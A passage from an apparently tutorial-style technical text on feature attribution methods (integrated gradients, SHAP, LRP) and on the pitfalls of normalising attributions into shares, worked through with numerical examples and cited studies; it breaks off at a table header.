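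1. The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of Shapley-value methods, both qualify.
2. The baseline, or at least part of the baseline distribution, lies outside the range of ±δ around the feature's value.
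3. The set of possible models is rich enough. It must include models that behave in either of the two ways within the range and are piecewise linear with two pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this condition.

Under these conditions, no rule that uses only the attributions can guarantee better results than guessing. If a rule correctly identifies each rising model at least 80% of the time, it correctly identifies some falling models at most 20% of the time.

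A model with a single feature shows why. Completeness fixes the attribution at F(x) − F(b), so it depends only on the two endpoints. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2, and compare two models:

- The first rises steadily from 0 to 1.
- The second rises to 1.5 at x = 1 and then falls to 1 at x = 2.

The feature gets an attribution of 1 in both models. Raising the feature slightly above 2 raises the output of the first model and lowers the output of the second. If the feature is an applicant's income and the output is a loan score, the attribution doesn't show whether a higher income would raise the score.

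The plain gradient gives the correct answer to this question if the change is small enough. In the worked example, integrated gradients gives x2 an attribution of −1, but the slope for x2 is zero at (2, 1), so a small change in x2 has no effect on f. Gradient × input gives x2 an attribution of zero, which correctly describes this local response but not the change from the baseline.

Researchers do draw the kind of conclusion that the theorem shows can be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival.

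The theorem concerns guarantees, not how often such conclusions are wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that frequency for one family of models, ax^n − x explained at x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For the baselines they consider, the attribution and the slope have different signs in 25% to 50% of the models.

The theorem also does not affect the original purpose of completeness. In the example with two models, an attribution of 1 correctly accounts for the change in output from the baseline in both cases, but it does not predict how the output will respond if the input changes further.

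### How well do complete methods predict responses in practice?

Trained networks might be better behaved than the theorem's worst cases. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular datasets, on subjects such as wine, credit approval and the age of abalone, and three image collections. They trained ten networks on each dataset and explained 20 test cases per network. Then they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. They used the attributions to predict two things:

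- whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it would, which matters to someone who wants a different decision
- whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, which matters to someone who suspects that a model relies on something irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray

SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. The plain gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

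With integrated gradients, an all-zero baseline generally did worse than one with every feature at its minimum, although both were often close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues see no way to know in advance which baseline suits a task without strong knowledge of the data and the model.

The formula for integrated gradients may explain part of this difference. The researchers had standardised the data in the tables, so a baseline of zero was the average of each feature. If a feature is below its average, x_i − b_i is negative, so a positive slope gives it a negative attribution. The researchers predicted the direction of the response only from whether the attribution exceeded a threshold, and this test gives the wrong direction in such cases. With the minimum as the baseline, x_i − b_i is never negative, so the attribution has the same sign as the average slope.

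A careful user could avoid this mistake by dividing the attribution by x_i − b_i. The experiments may therefore understate how much someone could learn from integrated gradients, but they test a common way of reading attributions. The theorem also covers the careful user, because it applies to every rule for a given input and baseline.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by changing the feature and running the model again, which can take many runs. In one example, they test whether a 5% change to ten watermark pixels can change the output by more than 1%. If the output never changes faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such a change with over 90% probability and no false positives.

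### Forcing the sum to match

Some users may want to correct attributions that do not add up. In the worked example, the gradient × input attributions sum to 8 instead of 6. Two obvious corrections are to multiply both attributions by 6/8, which gives (6, 0), or to subtract 1 from each, which gives (7, −1).

In this example, subtracting the excess equally from both attributions gives the same result as integrated gradients, because gradient × input counts the product x1x2 = 2 twice and so makes each attribution too high by 1. The results also match for any model that is the sum of a constant, a multiple of each of two features and a multiple of their product, if the baseline is zero.

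The match disappears if we add a third feature that doesn't interact with the others, or if we square one of the features:

| Function and input | Gradient × input | Change to match | Scaled | Subtracted equally | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f at (2, 1) | 8, 0 | 6 | 6, 0 | 7, −1 | 7, −1 |
| f + 5x3 at (2, 1, 1) | 8, 0, 5 | 11 | 6.77, 0, 4.23 | 7.33, −0.67, 4.33 | 7, −1, 5 |
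| x1 × x2² at (1, 1) | 1, 2 | 1 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0, 1 | 0.33, 0.67 |

In the second row, x3 contributes exactly 5, but both corrections reduce its attribution to compensate for an error that involves only x1 and x2. In the third row, only scaling gives the right result. Scaling works whenever multiplying all the features by α multiplies the output by a fixed power of α. All the slopes then shrink by the same factor on the way to the zero baseline, so gradient × input is wrong by the same factor for every feature.

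Scaling keeps the ranking of the features and leaves zeros at zero. It fails if the attributions add up to zero, as in the saturated function, and it produces very large values if the sum is close to zero. If the sum and the change have opposite signs, it reverses the sign of every attribution. Subtracting the same amount from every attribution has none of these problems, but it gives a nonzero attribution to features that the model ignores.

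Either correction also erases the residual. A reader who sees (6, 0) cannot tell that the original attributions added up to 8, or that x2 should have received −1. It is better to use more steps if too few caused the residual, or to report the bias if omitting it was the cause.

### Publishing the residual

Michiels and colleagues report their attributions without any such correction and publish the residuals separately. Their method is complete in theory, but it estimates some slopes from differences between neighbouring points on the path, which adds a numerical error that ordinary integrated gradients does not have. They measure the residual for each case n,

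δ_n = Σ_i (attribution of feature i) − (F(x_n) − F(b_n))

and then divide the sum of the sizes of the residuals by the sum of the sizes of the changes in output. Averaging the ratio for each case would be less reliable, because a single case with almost no change in output could dominate the average.

On simulated data with 100 to 1,000 features, the new method's relative residual was between 0.14% and 0.20% with 100 steps. For ordinary integrated gradients, it was less than one part in ten million. The comparison favours ordinary integrated gradients because the explained model was linear, and with constant slopes they involve no approximation.

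The residuals were larger on real data. The researchers trained a network on the activity of 6,941 genes to predict whether a cell had been exposed to interferon, an immune signalling protein. The median size of the residual was 0.068, compared with 0.003 for ordinary integrated gradients. The researchers argue that residuals of this size are unlikely to affect their conclusions, which depend only on how the attributions rank the genes.

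This is plausible for the genes at the top of the ranking. But errors in individual attributions can cancel in the sum, so a small residual does not guarantee that genes with similar attributions are in the right order. For this dataset, the researchers report only absolute residuals, because many cells had almost no change in output. Without the typical size of the change, readers cannot tell whether 0.068 is small or large by comparison.

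## What does a normalised attribution share mean?

An attribution of 7 is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Researchers therefore often divide attributions by a total and report percentages, or rescale them to run from 0 to 1. But they can choose from several totals, and what the percentages mean depends on which one they use.

### Five ways to normalise the same attributions

Let A_i be the attribution of feature i. These are the common normalisations:

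- The signed share divides by the sum of the attributions: A_i / Σ_j A_j.
- The absolute share ignores signs: |A_i| / Σ_j |A_j|.
- The positive-only share first sets negative attributions to zero: max(A_i, 0) / Σ_j max(A_j, 0).
- Division by the largest value uses the size of the largest attribution: A_i / max_j |A_j|.
- Separate scaling divides positive attributions by the largest positive one, and negative attributions by the size of the most negative one.

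In the worked example, integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives 7 and −1:

| Normalisation | Divisor | x1 | x2 | What it discards besides the total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed share | 6 | 117% | −17% | Nothing, but a negative total reverses all signs and the order |
| Absolute share | 8 | 87.5% | 12.5% | Signs and cancellation |
| Positive-only share | 7 | 100% | 0% | Everything that lowers the output |
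| Division by the largest | 7 | 1 | −0.14 | Nothing |
| Separate scaling | 7 and 1 | 1 | −1 | How positive and negative attributions compare in size |

All five discard the total size. Attributions of 0.007 and −0.001 would produce the same table, although the output would have changed by 0.006 instead of 6. A reader can recover the original numbers from a signed share only if the author also reports the total.

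Absolute shares can also change the order of the features. Attributions of 3 and −5 become 37.5% and 62.5%, so the feature that lowered the output ranks first. Absolute shares hide cancellation too, because attributions of 7 and −1 have the same absolute shares as 7 and 1, even though the output rises by 6 in the first case and 8 in the second.

This normalisation has many variants. Chen and colleagues divide each token's score by the total positive credit but keep the negative scores, which gives 100% and −14% for our example scores of 7 and −1. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) divides each value in a map by the square root of the map's average squared value. For the same scores, that is √((49 + 1)/2) = 5, so the results are 1.4 and −0.2. This keeps signs, order and ratios, and puts maps from different methods on a similar scale before the paper measures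 the distances between them.

Setting negative attributions to zero can remove a feature that raises the class's score. Suppose fur raises a network's score for "dog" by 1 and its score for "cat" by 3. Fur then has a positive attribution for the dog score, but it can lower the probability of "dog". If it does, shares computed only from positive attributions leave the fur out when the probability is being explained. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) calls such a feature a weak positive contributor and argues that negative values on the object therefore do not necessarily indicate a bad explanation.

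### Which sentence does each share support?

Each normalisation supports a different statement about the worked example:

- Signed share: x1's attribution equals 117% of the rise in output from the baseline, and x2's offsets 17%.
- Absolute share: x1's attribution makes up 87.5% of the combined size of the attributions.
- Positive-only share: x1 has all of the positive attribution.
- Division by the largest: x2's attribution is negative and one seventh the size of x1's.
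- Separate scaling: x1 has the largest positive attribution and x2 the most negative one.

None of them supports the claim that x1 caused 87.5% of the output. The output is 10, and 87.5% of that is 8.75, which is more than x1's attribution of 7 and more than the whole change of 6. The 87.5% is a percentage of 8, which we get by adding a rise of 7 to a fall of 1 as if both were rises.

A share also doesn't measure how much of the output a feature caused. If we set x1 to zero and keep x2, the output falls from 10 to 2, a drop of 80%. This figure differs from all the shares because x1 interacts with x2. Even the 80% describes only the model. Sarpong and Commey stress that attributions describe causal effects only under assumptions about how the data were generated, and that authors rarely state these assumptions. A large share for income in a loan model does not show that a pay rise would make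 an applicant more likely to repay.

### When the total is close to zero

Signed shares become unstable when positive and negative attributions nearly cancel. For the same input, (2, 1), moving the baseline to (1, −2.9), where f = 9.9, makes the total attribution only 0.1. Integrated gradients splits this total into 2.05 and −1.95, so the signed shares are 2050% and −1950%.

| Baseline | Attributions | Total | Signed shares | Absolute shares |
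|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 7, −1 | 6 | 117%, −17% | 87.5%, 12.5% |
| (0, 2) | 9, 1 | 10 | 90%, 10% | 90%, 10% |
| (1, −2.9) | 2.05, −1.95 | 0.1 | 2050%, −1950% | 51%, 49% |
| (1, −3) | 2, −2 | 0 | undefined | 50%, 50% |
| (1, −3.1) | 1.95, −2.05 | −0.1 | −1950%, 2050% | 49%, 51% |

Between the third and the last row, each attribution changes by only 0.1, but each signed share changes by 4,000 percentage points and switches sign. The baseline affects both the numerator of a signed share, which is the attribution, and the denominator, which is the total. When the total is near zero, a tiny change in it is a huge relative change. Small numerical errors can therefore also change the share greatly. With the baseline (1, −2.9), an error of 0.05 in x1's attribution would change its signed share from 2050% to 1400%.

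In the last row, x1 has a positive attribution but a negative share, because the total is negative. The sign of a share would also depend on the total in the climate study by Mamalakis and colleagues, where the change in output was +1.3 °C with one baseline and −0.3 °C with another. A region with an attribution of +0.1 °C would have a signed share of 8% in the first case and −33% in the second.

Totals near zero are not rare, because they occur whenever a case's output is close to the baseline's output. A baseline with a neutral prediction therefore produces small totals for all cases with average predictions.

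Absolute shares change little with the near-cancellation, because their denominator is small only if all the attributions are small. But they can also hide a real change, as when x2's attribution switches from −1 to +1 between the first two rows and its absolute share only moves from 12.5% to 10%.

One way to handle a zero denominator is to add a small constant to it. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) adds 10⁻¹² when computing absolute shares of Shapley values. If every Shapley value is zero, each share is then 0 and the shares no longer add up to 100%. The paper also uses the shares to compute an effective number of contributing cues, 2^H, where H is the entropy of the shares. If all the shares were 0, H would be 0 and the effective number would be 1, as if a single cue explained everything. Leaving the shares undefined avoids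 this.

Adding a tiny constant to the denominator would not help signed shares, since 0.1 plus 10⁻¹² is still about 0.1. Chen and colleagues use a much stronger correction in their backward pass, where they put a soft floor on the denominator. Like the stabiliser in LRP, this floor does not conserve the total exactly.

With some methods, the total of the scores has no meaning. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns a score for each internal part of a language model by testing which k parts to keep. It compares the scores only with each other, so only their differences are meaningful, and adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing in the method. Training happens to keep their sum at exactly zero, so signed shares are undefined. Shares of the absolute scores can be calculated, but they are arbitrary. For example, scores of 3, 1 and −4 have absolute shares of 37.5%, 12.5% and 50%.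 Adding 4 to each gives the equally valid scores 7, 5 and 0, with shares of 58%, 42% and 0%.

### Does twice the attribution mean twice the effect?

People naturally read a feature with a 40% share as twice as important as one with a 20% share. Dividing all attributions by the same total does not change their ratios, so this reading is justified only if the original attributions support it.

Wang, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretations*, start from the model 2x1 + x2 at (1, 1). Any method that gives x1 the higher attribution ranks the features correctly, including one that gives it 99%. Only a ratio of 2:1 matches the effects. They turn this into a criterion called proportionality. Take any two sets of features with total attributions S_1 and S_2, and set each set to its baseline values in turn. The attributions are proportional if

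(change in output from removing set 1) / (change in output from removing set 2) = S_1 / S_2

Sundararajan and Najmi use "proportionality" for a different property, which concerns attributions and feature values. Proportionality as used here also differs from completeness. For example, if both inputs to 2x1 + x2 increase by 1, attributions of 4 and 2 are proportional but add up to twice the change in output.

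If a model just adds up separate effects of its features, removing a feature changes the output by exactly its attribution under integrated gradients or the Shapley value, so the ratio of two attributions equals the ratio of the removal effects. This can fail when features interact. For x1 × x2² at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives attributions of 1/3 and 2/3, but setting either feature to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. The 1:2 ratio does describe the effects of small percentage changes, since raising x1 by 1% raises the output by 1% and raising x2 by 1% raises it by about 2%.

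To measure proportionality on photographs, Wang and colleagues keep only the pixels with positive attributions and compare two ways of removing the same share k of the total:

1. Remove pixels from the highest attribution downwards until they account for k.
2. Starting again from the full image, remove pixels from the lowest positive attribution upwards until they account for k.
3. Compare the two outputs, which should be equal.
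4. Repeat for all values of k from 0 to 1 and measure the area between the two curves. Perfect proportionality gives an area of zero.

A second version adds pixels to a blank image instead of removing them. The researchers applied both versions to 9,600 ImageNet pictures and the network VGG16. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and a smoothed version of gradient × input did slightly better when pixels were removed. LRP and guided backpropagation did slightly better when pixels were added, and no method was clearly best at everything.

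Completeness did not help much. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were not significantly more proportional than gradient × input. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions over all features. It does not require any smaller set of pixels to have an effect that matches its attributions.

A few bright pixels can hold as much attribution as thousands of faint ones, and blacking out thousands of scattered pixels may disrupt the network's output for reasons unrelated to what those pixels show. This weakness in the test could explain part of the gap between the curves.

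*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) tests a related property. It sums the attributions of several sources in a language model's prompt to predict the effect of removing those sources together. The test requires only that sets with higher sums have larger effects, so a method could do well even if twice the attribution did not mean twice the effect.

*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests the simplest case, in which equal effects should get equal attributions. It uses a network whose weights were set by hand to count the pixels of each colour and pick the most common colour. Each pixel of a colour adds the same amount to the count, so a faithful method should treat them all alike. DeepSHAP highlighted the right areas, but it gave some pixels positive attributions and nearby pixels of similar colour negative ones. Absolute shares would have hidden this failure because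 taking absolute values removes the signs.

### Is it the image or the text?

*Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses absolute shares to report how much a classifier relies on an image and how much on the accompanying text. In its motivating example, a network diagnoses a collapsed lung although the written report rules it out. The shares are 86.8% for the image, 12% for the text and 1.2% for their interaction. The network had relied on a tube visible in the image, and removing the tube changed the diagnosis.

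Their baseline is an edited image and text that together change the prediction. They run the classifier on all four combinations of original and edited inputs, and record the log-odds v of the original prediction:

- image effect = v(original image, edited text) − v(both edited)
- text effect = v(edited image, original text) − v(both edited)
- interaction = v(both original) − v(both edited) − image effect − text effect

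The three terms add up to the total change by construction. Each share is the size of one term divided by the sum of the three sizes.

The same method applied to the worked example gives effects of 6 for x1 and −2 for x2 and an interaction of 2, so the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. The Shapley value splits the interaction evenly between the features, which raises x1's value from 6 to 7 and changes x2's from −2 to −1. The absolute shares then become 87.5% and 12.5%. Much of this change occurs because half of the interaction partly cancels x2's negative effect.

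Hasić and colleagues state that a normalised share measures magnitude, not support for the prediction, and that absolute values hide both signs and cancellation. They leave the shares undefined when all three terms are zero, though the signed terms remain valid. They display the shares but use the signed terms to detect unusual predictions.

The method was tested on two classifiers trained to read a number, one from the image and the other from the text. It gave the image an average share of 87.7% for the first classifier and the text 88.5% for the second, and it gave the correct source the larger share for all 100 inputs per classifier. Gradient × input also reported percentages, but it wrongly gave the image the larger share, 77.3%, for the classifier that needed only the text.

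A share can reach 100% without any strong evidence, as another test by Hasić and colleagues shows. When they corrupted the text completely, its original and edited versions became identical, so the text effect and the interaction had to be zero. The image then gets 100% as long as its effect is not exactly zero, even if it changes the log-odds by only 0.01. They point out that a 100% share does not necessarily mean stronger evidence or a correct prediction.

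### Why did discarding negative values predict gaze best?

In *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) got their best results by discarding negative attributions. In a 1999 experiment, people looked at a scene while listening to a sentence. After "The boy will eat", they tended to look at the cake before anyone mentioned it. After "The boy will move", they did not single it out, because several of the objects could be moved.

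The researchers asked whether attributions from CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, show the same pattern. They used an extension of integrated gradients that gives an attribution to every pair of a word and an image patch. For each of the 18 scenes, they computed the attribution of the target object minus the average attribution of the other objects. Then they tested whether this difference was larger after verbs like "eat". They compared four treatments of the attributions on four versions of CLIP:

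| Treatment | Models with a significant effect before the object is named | p-values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 4 | 0.20 to 0.88 |
| Set negative values to zero | 4 of 4 | 0.002 to 0.011 |
| Shift all values so that the lowest is zero | 3 of 4 | below 0.001 to 0.10 |
| Softmax | 2 of 4 | 0.005 to 0.19 |

Shankar and colleagues conclude that negative attributions are unreliable, or at least uninformative for this task, but their comparison does not quite show this because the treatments may also differ in scale. According to the main text, the second treatment removes the negative attributions and then rescales the rest to add up to 1, but the formula in the appendix only removes them.

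The shift is even more puzzling, because adding the same amount to every object cannot change the difference between the target and the average of the others. By the appendix formula, the third row should therefore be identical to the first. It isn't, so the treatment must have included another step, probably division by the total. This would put all the scenes on the same scale and prevent a few scenes with very large attributions from dominating the rest. Shifting also gave lower p-values than removing negative values on three of the four models, so much of the improvement may come from rescaling rather than from discarding negative evidence.

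The softmax did poorly partly because it depends on the scale of the attributions. It turns 7 and −1 into 99.97% and 0.03%, but 0.007 and −0.001 into 50.2% and 49.8%. In this study it gave the objects almost equal shares.

There is evidence that the normalised attributions predict gaze, at least for 18 scenes and four models, but this is weak evidence that they explain CLIP. People cannot look at an object for a negative amount of time, and the proportions of time they spend looking at different parts of a scene add up to 100%. A non-negative share therefore has the right form for gaze data, even if the negative attributions correctly identify patches that lower the match between text and image.

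To find out whether the negative attributions describe the model accurately, we would have to change those patches and see whether the match improves. If a model processes scenes very differently from people, an accurate explanation of it would predict gaze badly. Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a link between attribution and gaze. They also excluded a fifth model because it gave the target negative attributions from the start of the verb.

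### Heatmaps normalise without saying so

An attribution map displayed on a photograph is normalised, even if its author doesn't say so, because software has to convert attributions into brightness. *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposes that a pixel with twice the attribution should look twice as bright. The simplest way to do this is to give the largest attribution the maximum brightness of 255 and scale the others in proportion. This is done separately for positive values, shown in green, and negative values, shown in red, so the brightest green and the brightest red may represent very different amounts of attribution.

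Making each pixel's brightness proportional to its attribution hid most of the attribution. For a photograph of a fireboat, only about the top 500 pixels were visible, and they held 7.7% of the total. The faintest of the pixels that together held 75% of the positive attribution had 1/25 of the largest value, a brightness of about 10 out of 255, which looks black. A viewer would typically need to see about 150,000 of the million pixels to see 80% of the total.

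Sundararajan and colleagues fix this by clipping, which means treating all values above a threshold as equal to it. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, the ratio of 25 falls to 5 and the faint pixel gets a brightness of about 50. The top 1% of pixels then all look the same, although the largest attribution is about five times the threshold, so readers can't compare amounts within the brightest areas. Clipping can still make a map more useful. For a retinal photograph, the unclipped map did not show many of the small haemorrhages, and both eye doctors who assessed the image preferred the clipped version.

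Some papers clip much more. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) clips values to the range between the 80th and 99th percentiles, then rescales that range to run from 0 to 1. Four fifths of the pixels therefore become 0 and look as though they had no attribution.

Taking absolute values before drawing a map is another hidden choice. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that ignoring the sign can make maps from two very different networks look alike. However, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* found that three gradient-based methods consistently did better with absolute values. One explanation is that a gradient's sign shows whether the output would rise or fall if the pixel became brighter, not whether the pixel's actual value supports the class. Absolute values are easier to defend for a plain gradient than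 for a method that divides up a change in output, where the sign does show whether the pixel's value supports the class.

Many programs also apply min–max scaling, which subtracts the lowest value and divides by the range:

(A_i − min_j A_j) / (max_j A_j − min_j A_j)

Min-max scaling turns attributions of 7, 3 and −1 into 1, 0.5 and 0. The feature that lowered the output now looks irrelevant, and the ratio of the other two changes from 7:3 to 2:1. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that a single outlier can make a map scaled this way uninformative, because it stretches the range and makes all the other values look about equal.

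Min–max scaling can make a map highlight something that is absent, because it always gives the map's highest pixel a value of 1. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) maps where a concept appears in an image and tests these maps on photographs with small letter tags added. With each map scaled by its own minimum and maximum, the maps for the letter C averaged 0.44 on images without that letter. With fixed limits estimated from example images, they averaged 0.0001.

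## Can attribution shares be compared across inputs, feature groups and models?

Comparing attribution shares can mislead, much as a heatmap scaled to its own range can make an absent letter look important. Each share is an attribution divided by the total for one input and one model. Yet researchers often compare shares with different totals, for example when they report that a network relies mostly on text across a whole dataset, or that one translation model uses the source sentence more than another.

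Shares are appealing for comparing models whose outputs have different scales, because dividing by the total removes the output's units. Whether the comparison is valid depends on how we average the shares, how many features each group contains and how large the totals were.

### Mean shares and pooled shares

Suppose a feature has an attribution of 1 out of a total of 2 for one input, and 10 out of 100 for another. Its shares are 50% and 10%, so its mean share is 30%. If we add up the attributions before dividing, we get 11 out of 102, a pooled share of 10.8%.

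The mean share and the pooled share are both correct. The mean share gives every input the same weight, so it describes a typical input. The pooled share weights each input by its total attribution, so a few inputs with very large totals can determine the result. Authors who write "30% on average" should state which one they calculated.

A mean also does not show how the shares vary between inputs. A model that always relies equally on image and text has a mean image share of 50%. So does a model that uses only the image for half the inputs and only the text for the rest.

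Signed shares are especially hard to average, because a total near zero can produce a share like the 2050% in the previous section. One such case among 100 inputs raises the mean by about 20 percentage points.

### Many small attributions against one large one

Suppose a text has 100 tokens whose attributions alternate between +0.01 and −0.01, and one other token with an attribution of 1. The share of the 100 tokens depends on how we combine their attributions:

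| Way of combining a group | The 100 tokens | The single token | Share of the 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the signed attributions | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Add the sizes | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Square, add and take the square root | 0.1 | 1 | 9% |
| Average the sizes | 0.01 | 1 | 1% |

Adding the sizes gives the two groups equal shares, although the 100 tokens together do not change the output. If their tiny values are just noise from an approximate method, noise makes up half of the explanation, and its share would be even larger in a longer text. Averaging the sizes removes the advantage of a large group. But if the 100 tokens each contributed +0.01, averaging would still give them a share of only 1%, even though together they would raise the output as much as the single token does.

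The best way to combine attributions within a group depends on the question. The signed sum measures the group's net effect, while the average describes a typical member. The sum of absolute values measures the group's total attribution before positive and negative values cancel, which is rarely what readers take "the text contributed 50%" to mean.

### Equal shares of unequal changes

Shares omit the size of the total, which also matters when we average shares across inputs. Suppose the log-odds of a diagnosis start at 0, and two symptoms raise them by 3 and 1 for one patient and by 0.003 and 0.001 for another. The shares are 75% and 25% for both patients, but the probability rises from 50% to 98% for the first and only to 50.1% for the second.

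A mean share weights these patients equally, although the model hardly reacted to the second. Pooling would give the first patient a thousand times as much weight, but it only makes sense if both totals have the same units. Reporting the totals alongside the shares is simpler.

### The same comma under three metrics

Researchers score grammar-correction software with metrics that give each corrected sentence a single number, which does not show which corrections helped. In *Improving Explainability of Sentence-level Metrics via Edit-level Attribution for Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Vasselli and Watanabe (2024) use Shapley values to divide the change in score among the individual edits. They then divide each value by the sum of the absolute values, keeping its sign, so the results no longer show how large the change in score was.

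One of their examples has six edits, including a comma after "Further more" and a change from "u" to "you". Here is how three metrics treat the comma:

| Metric | Change in the sentence's score | Attribution of the comma | Sum of the sizes of all six | Normalised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOME | 0.298 | 0.068 | 0.299 | 0.229 |
| IMPARA | −0.027 | 0.068 | 0.760 | 0.090 |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 1266.3 | 250.7 | 1266.0 | 0.198 |

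SOME and IMPARA give the comma the same attribution, but its share is more than twice as large under SOME. IMPARA's total change is tiny because the edit from "u" to "you" has an attribution of −0.361, and the gains from other edits nearly cancel it. The sum of absolute attributions is still large because it counts changes in both directions. A signed share would be useless here, since 0.068 divided by −0.027 is about −250%.

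Goto and colleagues normalise because an attribution of 0.2 matters more or less depending on the sentence's score. They also want to compare metrics with different ranges, such as perplexity, whose attributions run into the hundreds, and SOME, whose attributions are a few hundredths. The shares allow them to say that the comma has a bigger part in SOME's assessment of this sentence than in IMPARA's, but not which metric reacted more strongly to it.

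Normalised values are harder to compare across sentences. Goto and colleagues average them for each type of error and find that the metrics tend to give little weight to edits to capital letters and spaces. But an edit that is alone in its sentence always gets +1 or −1 if it has any effect, whereas six edits in one sentence have an average absolute value of 1/6. A type of error that often occurs alone would therefore get larger values than one that usually occurs among many others, even if the metric were equally sensitive to both. Comparing sentences with the same number of edits would help to show whether the differences come from the metrics or from the number of edits per sentence.

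Some evidence suggests that the size of the normalised values can be compared across sentences. Researchers compared the sign of each value with human reference corrections, using only sentences with at least two edits. Agreement was about 70%, and it improved as they included edits with larger normalised values. They did not run the same test on the raw attributions, so we can't tell whether normalising helped.

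### How much does a translation depend on the source?

A translation model writes its output one token at a time, using the source sentence and the part of the translation it has already written, called the target prefix. A model that relies too little on the source may produce fluent text with the wrong content.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, pointed out that no existing method explicitly measured the source and target contributions against each other, and adapted LRP to the Transformer to do so. Because LRP conserves the relevance it passes back, the relevance that reaches the source tokens can serve as the source's share of a prediction. This share is an ordinary percentage only if the rule never passes back negative relevance.

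They found that models trained on more data tend to rely more on the source and to concentrate relevance on fewer tokens. Training went through distinct stages, with the source's influence decreasing at first and increasing later.

Group size also matters here, because the prefix grows with every token while the source stays the same length. At the first token there is no prefix, so the source gets the whole share. At the twentieth, the attribution is split between the source and 19 earlier tokens. If we compared the source's share at the second token of one translation with its share at the twentieth token of another, any difference could come from the length of the prefix as well as the model's behaviour.

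The source's share can also fall without the model using the source less. If the source contributes 3 and the prefix 1, the source's share is 75%. If the prefix's contribution then grows to 3, the source's share falls to 50%, although it still contributes 3.

Comparing stages in the training of one model avoids much of this trouble, since the architecture, test sentences and positions can all stay the same. Shares can also be used to compare models trained on different amounts of data if these are kept the same. Comparisons between different architectures are weaker because LRP may need different rules for them.

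In 2022, Ferrando and colleagues measured the source's share differently, by extending a method that tracks how tokens mix from layer to layer so that it covers both the source and the target prefix. Dale and colleagues then used a low source contribution to detect hallucinations, which are translations detached from the source. For this comparison across inputs within one model, the share need not be an exact percentage, as long as it is lower for hallucinations than for sound translations often enough to be useful.

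### Three ways to give a modality its share

For models that combine text with images, sound or video, a similar question is how much each kind of input, or modality, contributes. In 2023, Parcalabescu and Frank proposed MM-SHAP, which computes Shapley values for image patches and text tokens, adds up their absolute values and reports each modality's share of the total. The measure does not depend on whether the model's answer is correct, so it can show that an accurate model hardly uses the image. Of the six models they tested, some relied more on the text and others more on the image.

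Adding up the sizes of attributions makes the result depend on the number of patches and tokens, and on how much the attributions within a modality cancel. Hasić and colleagues (2026) avoid the dependence on patch and token counts by replacing each modality as a whole.

Yerramilli, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Regularization for Multimodal Paradigms*, use gradients instead of Shapley values. Their networks classify video clips from sound and pictures. The calculation has four steps:

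1. Encode each modality as a list of numbers.
2. Multiply each number by the slope of the highest class output.
3. Combine the products for each modality by squaring them, adding them up and taking the square root.
4. Divide each modality's result by the sum over all modalities, and average these shares over a batch of clips.

Squaring reduces the advantage of a group with many small attributions, as with the 9% in the earlier example. But the implicit baseline for the encodings is zero, which may not represent "no sound" or "no picture".

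They also trained networks with a penalty for unequal shares, to stop one modality from dominating. The penalty worked on the shares but hardly affected accuracy:

| Training method | Audio/video shares | With the penalty | Accuracy | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 74/26 | 50/50 | 42.2% | 42.01% |
| Dropout, which switches off random units | 72/28 | 51/49 | 43.16% | 43.04% |
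| Learning from single-modality networks | 57/43 | 50/50 | 49.37% | 49.27% |

These results could mean that the networks really used the pictures more without getting better at the task, or that the penalty changed the gradients near each clip while leaving the decisions mostly the same. Removing the pictures and measuring the loss in accuracy would help decide between these explanations, but the table doesn't include that test.

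A rise in share from 26% to 50% is therefore not enough to conclude that a network depends more on video. Shares computed with the same formula on the same clips can be used to compare these networks' local sensitivity, but they are no longer independent evidence of balance because training directly optimised them.

### When two measures give opposite answers

Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, report both the total and the average attribution for each modality. They tested six models on multiple-choice questions about videos and treated each frame, word, number and punctuation mark as a separate feature. They removed frames by setting them to zero and words by replacing them with blanks. They used Shapley values, estimated from 5,000 combinations of features, to explain the model's score for the correct answer.

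For each question, they then calculated two shares for the video, the question and the answer options:

- The total share adds up the sizes of a modality's Shapley values and divides by the sum for all three.
- The per-feature share first averages the sizes within each modality, then divides by the sum of the three averages.

Both measures are averages over the questions in a dataset. The researchers divide each question's Shapley values by the largest one, but this divisor cancels in both shares. With either measure, if the three modalities contributed equally, each would get 33%.

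Here are the results for the video on 50 questions from EgoSchema, a dataset of clips filmed from a first-person view. The last two columns come from a separate test in which the researchers masked the whole video:

| Model | Frames | Total share | Per-feature share | Accuracy | Accuracy without video |
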